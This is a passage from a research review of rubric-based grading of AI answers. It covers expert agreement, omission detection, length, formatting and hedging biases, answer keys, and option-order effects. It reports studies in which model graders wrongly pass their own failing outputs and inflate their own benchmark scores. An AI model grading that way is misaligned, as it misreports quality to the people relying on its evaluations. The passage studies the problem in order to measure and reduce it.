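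A rubric's author can get some of the benefit of both approaches by revising the criteria on one batch of answers, then using the final criteria to grade a different batch. Hiding which model wrote each answer would make it harder to adjust the criteria in favour of a preferred model. The rubric would still need new criteria when later models made new mistakes, and scores from before and after such a change would not be directly comparable.

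### How far experts agree on verdicts

Recent benchmarks use experts instead of general online workers and give them much more specific criteria. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement on PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial questions, by having two experts grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The experts' average kappa was 0.589, which would mean agreement on about 79% of verdicts if half of the criteria were met. On a typical PRBench rubric of 16 or 17 criteria, they would disagree about three or four.

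The study also compared three model graders with both experts. The macro-F1 score gives equal weight to two graders' agreement on met criteria and their agreement on unmet criteria.

| Grader compared with the experts | Average kappa | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Akyürek and colleagues note that the macro-F1 scores are higher than those for physicians and model graders on HealthBench. This agreement between models and experts supports using a model to save money, but it cannot reveal a bias that both share.

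Experts agreed far more closely in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Specialists wrote about 15 to 60 criteria for each task and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each of three model answers met each criterion. Two other specialists regraded 1,127 of these answer-criterion pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two graders, was 0.912. At that level, if half of the criteria were met, two graders would disagree on fewer than one verdict in twenty.

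The wording of the criteria may partly explain why graders agree more on ProfBench than on PRBench. For one ProfBench criterion, graders check whether the answer gives a solution's pH as 9.05, within 0.05. For one criterion in the other benchmark, PRBench graders check whether the answer "explicitly defines a single point of failure", and they could more easily disagree about what counts as a definition. ProfBench has vague criteria too, such as one that requires findings to be presented clearly, but only 3% of its criteria concern style. The benchmarks also differ in their subjects, graders and statistics, which could contribute to the gap.

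ProfBench also guards against changing the criteria to suit an answer, because a reviewer had to approve each rubric before the specialist began grading. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even specialists' first drafts often had problems. The specialist who wrote a rubric also gave the original verdicts, and may have understood a criterion in ways its wording did not make clear. The high agreement with two other specialists suggests that this was rarely a problem.

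Graders disagree more when an answer only implies what a criterion requires. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes a patient with long-standing diabetes who reports dizziness, chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clinically plausible overview but left several points implicit or gave only broad recommendations. Physicians differed on whether this met specific criteria, and their agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case. These are the extremes of one illustrative case, so they don't show how often such disagreement occurs. A grader's general impression has the most room to influence a verdict when points are left implicit, because a generous grader can read the missing detail into a fluent overview.

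None of these agreement studies varied an answer's length or tone while keeping its content fixed. They show how consistently experts apply criteria, but not whether experts are less susceptible than other graders to the effect of confident wording that Hosking and colleagues found.

### Disagreement over what is missing

Experts and model graders can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared their judgments of whether medical answers for patients were complete. An answer counts as incomplete if it leaves out something the patient needs to know to make a safe decision. This is hard to judge with a rubric because the grader must notice what is missing.

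One of the two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and rated how harmful each omission could be. The researchers called an answer incomplete if it had at least one omission of moderate or greater severity, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

Three model graders then scored the answers with three rubrics of increasing detail: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question, which a model wrote after seeing physicians' criteria for similar questions. The researchers measured each grader's success by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one; random scoring would give 0.50.

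| Rubric | Llama 3.3-70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

No grader did much better than chance, and the checklist did not help. It made GPT-5 Mini stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini flagged almost every answer, so it caught essentially all of the incomplete ones, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same as their share of the whole dataset.

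This result applies to criteria that a model wrote. The other dataset, a selection of 1,281 HealthBench conversations, has criteria written by physicians, but it could not be used to test them fairly. The researchers had used GPT-4.1 to apply those same criteria when they decided which answers were complete, so any grader using the criteria was bound to agree with the labels, and they excluded scores from such graders. With the two general scales, the best AUC on HealthBench was 0.66.

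DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts across both datasets. When a model grader and the clinician both judged an answer incomplete, the model identified the clinician's concerns in only 24.6% of cases. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model grader's output said the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make lifting unsafe.

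The scoring behind the 24.6% was lenient, because a model that listed many gaps got full credit as long as the clinician's were among them. The figure is also uncertain because GPT-5 Mini judged whether the reasons matched, guided by a small set of human-labelled examples. Two clinicians might name different gaps in the same answer, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between them.

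When only the model grader called an answer incomplete, its most common mistake was to require something the clinician considered optional. This explained 50% to 81% of such cases, depending on the rubric, with the highest share under the checklist. When only the clinician called an answer incomplete, the model's output usually gave no sign that it had detected the problem. If a developer revised the answers based on the model's criticisms, many would gain optional details but still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

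## Controlled tests that vary length, formatting, fluency or confidence

Model graders are easier to test than people for the biases that agreement studies miss, because an experimenter can cheaply show them hundreds of answers that differ in wording but not in content. For example, in the wordiness test of *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a model adds a few explanatory or transitional phrases to an answer without changing its meaning.

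A controlled test shows whether a grader is biased. To find out whether a rubric reduces the bias, an experimenter has to run the test both with and without the rubric.

### Adding a list of criteria to the prompt

Soumik came closest to doing this. His 375 pairs include padded pairs, which he used to measure length bias, and 50 pairs that present the same content in markdown and in plain prose. He showed each of these 50 pairs in both orders so that any preference for the first answer would cancel out. A formatting score of +1 means the grader always chose markdown, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

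With a minimal prompt and no rubric, the formatting scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every grader, the formatting bias exceeded the position bias in size, and for all but Llama it also exceeded the length bias.

Some of the preference for formatting may be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematical questions, where a layout in steps can help the reader. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. But the two people in Soumik's human comparison chose markdown far less often than four of the graders did. They agreed with each other on 53% of the 30 pairs, which suggests the choice was close to random for human readers. Soumik was one of the two, so a larger panel with no stake in the result would give better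 evidence.

In another condition, Soumik included his five-part rubric in the prompt, covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. He compared the graders' choices with people's votes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and with the correct choices on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

| Grader | MT-Bench, no rubric | MT-Bench, rubric | LLMBar, no rubric | LLMBar, rubric |
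|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% |

The rubric made no significant difference on MT-Bench, though the sample was too small to detect effects smaller than four or five percentage points. On LLMBar, where a rubric should be most useful, it helped no model much, and Llama did eight points worse with it. That drop was significant on its own but not after correcting for the number of comparisons.

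These results provide little evidence about rubrics whose verdicts determine the score, because Soumik's graders did not have to choose the answer with the higher marks. The criteria were also broad enough that graders could favor headings under "clarity" and length under "completeness."

Soumik charts how the rubric affects each bias, averaged over four graders, but his tables of length bias cover only two other prompts. One was an instruction to reason step by step before choosing. The other combined step-by-step reasoning with the rubric. Soumik ran this second prompt twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the two runs disagreed.

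| Grader | Length bias, minimal prompt | Reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Four of the five graders chose the longer answer more often under the combined prompt. Reasoning alone explains much of that increase, so the rubric isn't the main cause. The further changes are also small, since 0.02 on this scale is one pair out of 50. Still, these results give no evidence that the rubric reduced length bias.

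Reasoning alone lowered formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but under the combined prompt it was 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for Claude. Swapping the order alone changed formatting bias by no more than 0.06, which suggests that the rubric is the more likely reason the improvement disappeared. Perhaps asking about clarity led the graders to reward layout, but Soumik did not test this.

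The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but both graders also became more favourable to padding. Higher agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a grader has become less biased, especially if those people also like long answers.

The paper is inconsistent in places. One passage gives the dataset size as 225 pairs, and another reports that every grader penalized padding, which contradicts the table. The paper also gives both two and three as the number of improvements that remained significant after statistical correction. These inconsistencies may be left over from an earlier version, since Soumik corrected the calculation of length bias during revision. The figures here come from the tables.

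### Exam questions with an official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, got a more favourable result with a different kind of rubric. He used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, with rubrics taken from the exam boards' published material. The rubrics included the official answer where the boards had released one. The grader chose one of the defined levels for each criterion, and those choices determined the score.

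GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote answers at three reasoning-effort settings, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts, each a score for one question rather than one criterion. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 0.99 of full marks, so the graders at least got the two ends of the scale right.

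Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. For each of the six graders, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. Taken alone, this correlation looks like a strong length bias.

The comparison between writers suggests the opposite. Sonnet 5's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Luna's average ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 depending on reasoning effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed. At high effort, Luna outscored Sonnet 5 by 0.055 with answers less than half as long.

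An invented example shows how both patterns can occur together. Suppose a terse writer and a wordy writer each answer a four-point question twice, once partly and once fully:

| Answer | Characters | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Terse, partial | 100 | 2 |
| Terse, full | 200 | 4 |
| Wordy, partial | 300 | 2 |
| Wordy, full | 400 | 4 |

Length and score have a rank correlation of 0.45 over the four answers, because each writer needs more words to make more of the required points. But the wordy writer and the terse one both average 3 points, so wordiness itself doesn't raise the score. Lin similarly explains his results by saying that length is a sign of completeness within a question but not across writing styles.

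This is a plausible reading, though the study did not hold content fixed. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and the graders gave a small bonus for length, the two effects could cancel and leave equal averages. Human marks might have revealed this, but no human scored the answers. Lin also reports the length comparison only for grading with the full rubric, so it can't show that the rubric removed a bias the graders would otherwise have had. The same limit applies to his finding that neither model favoured its own family's answers.

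Lin tested what the parts of the rubric contribute. He took the twelve questions with the most detailed scoring guidance, nine of which had an official answer, and had the same graders mark the same answers with less and less help. He measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders.

| What the grader received | Reliability | Change in average score |
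|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the graders more lenient and much less consistent. Their reasoning effort, which had barely mattered before, also began to matter. Without the official answer, a grader has to work out the right answer before it can mark a response.

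Removing the answer key hurt grading when the grader did not already know the answer. On a mathematics question and a civics question that the graders could solve themselves, the gaps between the six writers' scores stayed as wide as before. On questions that a grader could check only against the key, the gaps shrank to about a third of their former size. A confident tone is also most likely to be mistaken for knowledge on those questions.

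The list of criteria, which is what most people mean by a rubric, contributed very little in this experiment. Lin's title is easy to misread because he counts the official answer as part of the rubric. His ablation also measured consistency, not bias.

The study's essay results are a reason for caution about grading tasks that have no answer key. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the graders had a 26-level rubric or no rubric. The essays may have been that similar in quality, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose, and only human markers could determine which.

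### Misleading answers and the source of the criteria

Most prompts have no official answer, so grading depends more on the criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much it matters who writes them. They selected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that recorded which answer was better. They kept a pair if the prompt made complex demands, the reasoning behind an answer was faulty, or the worse answer was superficially attractive. A worse answer counted as superficially attractive if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident or professional in tone.

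Experts then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Graders chose the better answer with no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves from the prompt, or the experts' rubric. The table shows how often they were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
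| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two graders scored below chance, which is consistent with the misleading features swaying them. Every grader did better with its own rubric, but most gained less than seven points. The experts' rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

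The problem lay mostly in the criteria rather than in how they were applied. On a random sample of 100 pairs, people were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell similarly, from 83% to 54%.

In one prompt, a user asked what the savings would be from "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the grader preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked. The grader applied the criteria faithfully, but they rewarded unfounded confidence. The bias had moved into the choice of criteria, so improving the grader's verdicts would not fix it.

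Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rubric item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human list. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is a harsh word, since a criterion can be sensible even if it is missing from a human list of ten.

Writing more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. With two of the human criteria, picked at random, it reached 64.5%. This fits the theory, because a model that misunderstands what a prompt requires will probably repeat the mistake in every new rubric.

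Even with good criteria, the grader sometimes based its final choice on overall impression. One human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one answer did not supply it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. As in Soumik's experiment, the final choice did not have to follow from the criteria. Adding up points would prevent this particular failure, but an answer that breaks an essential requirement can then win by meeting several minor ones.

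RubricBench shows that good criteria can overcome misleading features, but not how much they protect against each one. The two answers in a pair differ in content as well as style, many pairs qualified for reasons other than style, and the main results group the pairs by subject rather than by potentially misleading feature. Some of the experts' advantage may also exist because the rubrics and the original preferences both came from people with similar ideas of a good answer.

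A grader can also perform worse with a rubric than without one. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured this on two datasets. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of responses in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the study used 350 pairs, all written by GPT-4o. PPE contains 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Each grader wrote its own rubrics.

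| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered both graders' scores by between 10 and 16 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the grader. For instance, the criterion "explains the reasoning" can't distinguish between two answers that both meet it. Scores below 50% could mean that the criteria favoured the worse answer, or that many pairs tied.

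In RubricBench, by contrast, rubrics written from the prompt alone helped slightly. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs that a quick judgment gets wrong, so their graders started with little accuracy to lose.

Having the model read sample answers before it wrote the criteria reversed most of the damage, but this beat using no rubric in only one of the four comparisons. The model could presumably see from the samples where answers to that prompt tend to differ. This resembles the compromise between fixed and drifting criteria, in which an author uses one batch of answers to settle the rubric and then grades another batch.

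The refined method starts from eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that overlap with others, as well as any that favour answers from a weak model (Llama 3-8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o). It stops after 15 rejected proposals, when the average rubric has grown from about seven criteria to about twenty. The final step gives less weight to criteria whose results tend to be correlated. This step matters least, since GPT-4o already reached 70.0% on JudgeBench with equal weights.

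The method makes rubrics more accurate but isn't designed to make them neutral about style. If the stronger model also writes longer and better-formatted answers, a criterion that rewards length or headings will pass the filter. Higher accuracy on PPE wouldn't reveal the problem, because Chatbot Arena's voters may also prefer such answers. Shen and colleagues did not compare answers with the same content but different lengths, so their results don't show whether the method increases or reduces that bias.

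### Hedged and confident wording

Tone is easier to isolate than length because a few words can change it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* added such words to answers to factual questions. The grader had a reference answer and had to decide only whether each answer was correct. The test had no list of criteria, but it resembles a rubric with one criterion and an answer key. The table shows the share of 844 correct GPT-4 answers that each grader accepted.

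| Grader | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, even though it had been given the right answer. It also rejected more of the wrong answers, up from 82.1% to 88.6%, so hedging seems to have made it stricter in general rather than worse at comparing facts. Confident wording did not lead any grader to accept more answers. The effect of hedging varied a great deal. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers from another chatbot fell by only 6.6 points.

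The human graders in the study were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%), with three people grading 100 answers of each kind. A strict grader might still defend rejecting some of the hedged answers. One of the added hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a reader could fairly ask whether an answer that begins that way commits to anything.

This looks very different from the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which online workers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. Those workers had to look up the facts themselves in a few minutes, while these graders had a reference answer. The tasks and the people also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reference answer keeps people from being swayed by tone more reliably than a separate accuracy criterion does.

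In a second test, the graders had no answer key and chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. Adding a hedge to the correct one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. The hedge hurt GPT-4o's grading less here than when it had a key. So a key doesn't guarantee protection from this bias, and the form of the question also matters. A grader that can compare two answers may find it easier to recognize that the hedged one is right.

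Hedging can lower a model's win rate enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3-70B as the grader, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when both answered plainly. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%. A developer who relied on such a grader would have good reason to train a model not to admit doubt.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested how hedging affects rubric scores. They prepared confident and hedged versions of answers to 100 job interview questions, mostly for software engineers. The hedged versions used phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", and the researchers checked by hand that the content was the same. Seven fairly small models scored the answers on a five-point rubric and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

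Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, which is 20% lower. The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap divided by the lower score. All seven models scored the confident version higher.

The models' written reasons show that tone affected their judgments of substance, another example of the halo effect, even though they used a rubric throughout. Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones, although the technical content was identical. It praised the clarity of 8 of the confident interviews and none of the hedged ones.

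The rubric, however, was a scale for rating each answer, not a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Tone can easily influence a judgment such as "demonstrates understanding." An employer might also argue that confidence is part of what an interview measures, though that wouldn't justify lower marks for technical knowledge. Neither hedging experiment graded the same answers with and without a rubric, so they don't show how much a rubric reduces the penalty. They show only that a large penalty can remain even with an answer key or a rating scale.

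Fluency is harder to vary on its own. The transitional phrases used in *Inside the Unfair Judge* make prose smoother but also longer, and correcting an answer's grammar can make its claims clearer. Lin's essays are the closest test of prose quality under a detailed rubric, but they have no human marks for comparison, so they can't show whether the graders rewarded polish, ignored it, or failed to notice it.

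### Writing the key into the criterion

A rubric helps most when the content is checkable and the grader has something to check it against. Lin's graders were consistent when they could compare an answer with an official one, and Zhang and colleagues' graders did well when experts had spelled out what the prompt required. Results were weak for broad qualities, such as clarity or understanding, and for criteria that a model wrote without seeing any answers.

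In the headache example, the criterion "Gives the correct daily maximum of paracetamol" can be checked, but it doesn't include the correct figure. A grader who doesn't know the limit must either work it out or trust the answer, and the long answer states its wrong figure very confidently. If the criterion is instead "States a daily maximum of 4 g, or eight 500 mg tablets", the grader only has to compare two numbers, and the bold heading above the wrong one is much less likely to affect the grade.

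The hedging results suggest that the rubric author could also state whether "I think it's eight tablets" meets the criterion, so that the grader doesn't have to decide how much doubt to allow. None of these experiments tested a criterion with that addition.

An answer key helps only with grading the claim it covers. It doesn't help with a criterion like "Explains the risks clearly", which has no official answer, and it doesn't reduce omissions or the incentive to add sentences.

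## Controlled tests of authorship, option order and rubric wording

Even when a criterion is precise and states the correct figure, the score can depend on things other than the answer's content. A grader may recognise its own writing, favour whichever score is listed last, or be influenced more by the criterion's wording than by the answer. Researchers have run controlled tests of each.

### Models that grade their own answers

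Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of its model family. Lin found no sign of it in exam grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it by having twelve models each write answers and then grade the answers from all twelve. Software can check every criterion in two of their benchmarks, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. IFEval tests whether answers follow simple instructions, such as using no commas. In LiveCodeBench, the answers are computer programs, and each criterion was a test that the program should pass.

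They counted false passes, which are failures that the grader marked as met. Suppose a grader's own programs fail 10 tests and it wrongly passes 3 of those failures, or 30%. It also grades two unrelated models. One fails 20 tests and gets 2 false passes (10%), and the other fails 40 and gets 8 (20%). The grader's self-preference ratio is its rate for itself divided by the average rate for the others:

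$$\frac{0.30}{(0.10 + 0.20)/2} = 2$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the grader's own family, since the grader may favour those too. The table shows LiveCodeBench results for seven of the twelve graders.

| Grader | Verdict accuracy | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
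| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader even though it had by far the highest ratio. Its programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so its 128 false passes were a small share of its verdicts. If it made no other mistakes on its own programs, those false passes would raise its score from 94.1% to 96.3%. By the same calculation, an unrelated model would gain about 0.4 points on average. A ratio of 20 therefore gives an advantage of roughly two points on this benchmark, which matters only when models' scores are close.

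A low ratio doesn't prove that a model grades well, either. Claude Haiku and GPT-5 wrongly passed their own failures equally often, but Haiku's ratio is under 2 because it was lenient with other models too. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 96% of other models', for a ratio of 1.03.

The IFEval ratios were much smaller overall, between 0.98 and 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1 after allowing for sampling error. GPT-5 had the highest, but it failed only 32 criteria there, too few to distinguish its ratio from no self-preference.

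### Harder mistakes, or favouritism?

GPT-5's failures may be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any grader to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. Among programs judged with 50% to 60% accuracy, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7. At 70% to 80% it was 7.4, and at 80% to 90% it was zero, because GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failing programs in that group.

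They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. This comparison doesn't fully equalise the difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one not. Still, difficulty alone seems unlikely to produce gaps that large.

The remaining effect may not be favouritism in the ordinary sense. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it grades. Another result from the study suggests that recognition plays some part. Nine open-weight graders (models whose developers publish the trained weights) had to say whether they had written each program. On their own LiveCodeBench programs, the ratio was 1.88 for those they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Programs that are easy to recognise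 may differ in other ways, though, and GPT-5 was not among the nine. The cause makes little difference to anyone reading a leaderboard, because a model that repeats its own mistake when grading inflates its score just as much as one that favours its own work.

When the researchers divided each grader's own programs into four groups by length, the combined ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest to 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no steady trend. Pombal and colleagues think longer answers are harder to evaluate. If so, a model that grades itself may favour its long answers even when each criterion is objective and none mentions length.

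### Medical answers and the size of the shift

HealthBench has no program to check each verdict, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five model graders as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Five of the twelve graders were stricter with their own answers than with other models', with ratios below 1. The lowest was 0.71, for Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers also measured the effect on final scores. For each grader, they took the difference between its score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the grader's average difference across all models so that a generally lenient grader would not look biased. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself an extra 10.9. Gemma 3 4B also gave the larger Gemma 3 12B an extra 8.5 points and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5.

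GPT-5 led the next model by about eight points in the reference scores, so its bonus did not decide first place. The gaps further down the table were only two or three points, and a bonus of that size could have changed the order.

These figures depend on a reference that may be wrong. The panel includes a GPT model, which probably hides some of the bias. When the researchers left the grader's own family out of the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. But GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the majority was wrong, and the method would count that as self-preference if GPT-5 was grading its own answer.

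A grader's extra leniency towards its own outputs varied by type of criterion. It was slightly greater for criteria that describe faults, and roughly twice as great, measured in odds, for those on emergency referrals and global health. The estimate for communication was 6.5 times, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38. The leniency was no smaller for criteria about accuracy than for those about completeness.

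### Does the rubric help?

On IFEval, the nine open-weight graders showed much stronger self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they gave a separate verdict on each criterion. The pairwise graders also received the list of criteria, so the list alone did not prevent the bias. Separate verdicts were not clearly better than a third format, in which the grader read one answer and stated what fraction of the criteria it met. The advantage may therefore come more from showing the grader one answer at a time than from splitting up the judgment.

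More reasoning showed no sign of reducing self-preference, although the sampling error is large. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the default setting to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

A panel of graders from different families did better on LiveCodeBench, where a majority vote of five lowered the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 could not outvote the other four graders, so some of the remaining 4.18 probably reflects how hard the failures in its programs are to spot.

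The panel's graders also share errors, as the theory predicts. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, where the only correct verdict was "not met". The five graders still agreed with one another more than they would by chance. Since the correct verdict never varied, they must have been making some of the same mistakes.

### The order of the options

Many rubrics describe several levels, say from 1 to 5, rather than asking for "met" or "not met". The grader picks one level, much as in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked whether graders choose a level partly because of its place in the list.

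Xu and colleagues tested whether graders favor certain positions in the list of score levels by having each answer graded ten times, with the levels in a different order each time. Ordinary scores can't show this, because a grader that often picks the last option when that option is 5 may be grading good answers. Five of the orders were rotations (1-2-3-4-5, then 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five were the same rotations backwards, so every level appeared exactly twice in every position. A grader that always gives an answer the same score will therefore choose each position twice, or 20% of the time, whatever that score is, and any departure from 20% comes from the position.

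The table shows how often six open-weight graders chose the first and last positions on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings.

| Grader | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma 3 27B favoured the last, so no single ordering suits every grader. The larger Gemma was more biased than the smaller one. Telling graders to ignore the order made almost no difference, but showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third.

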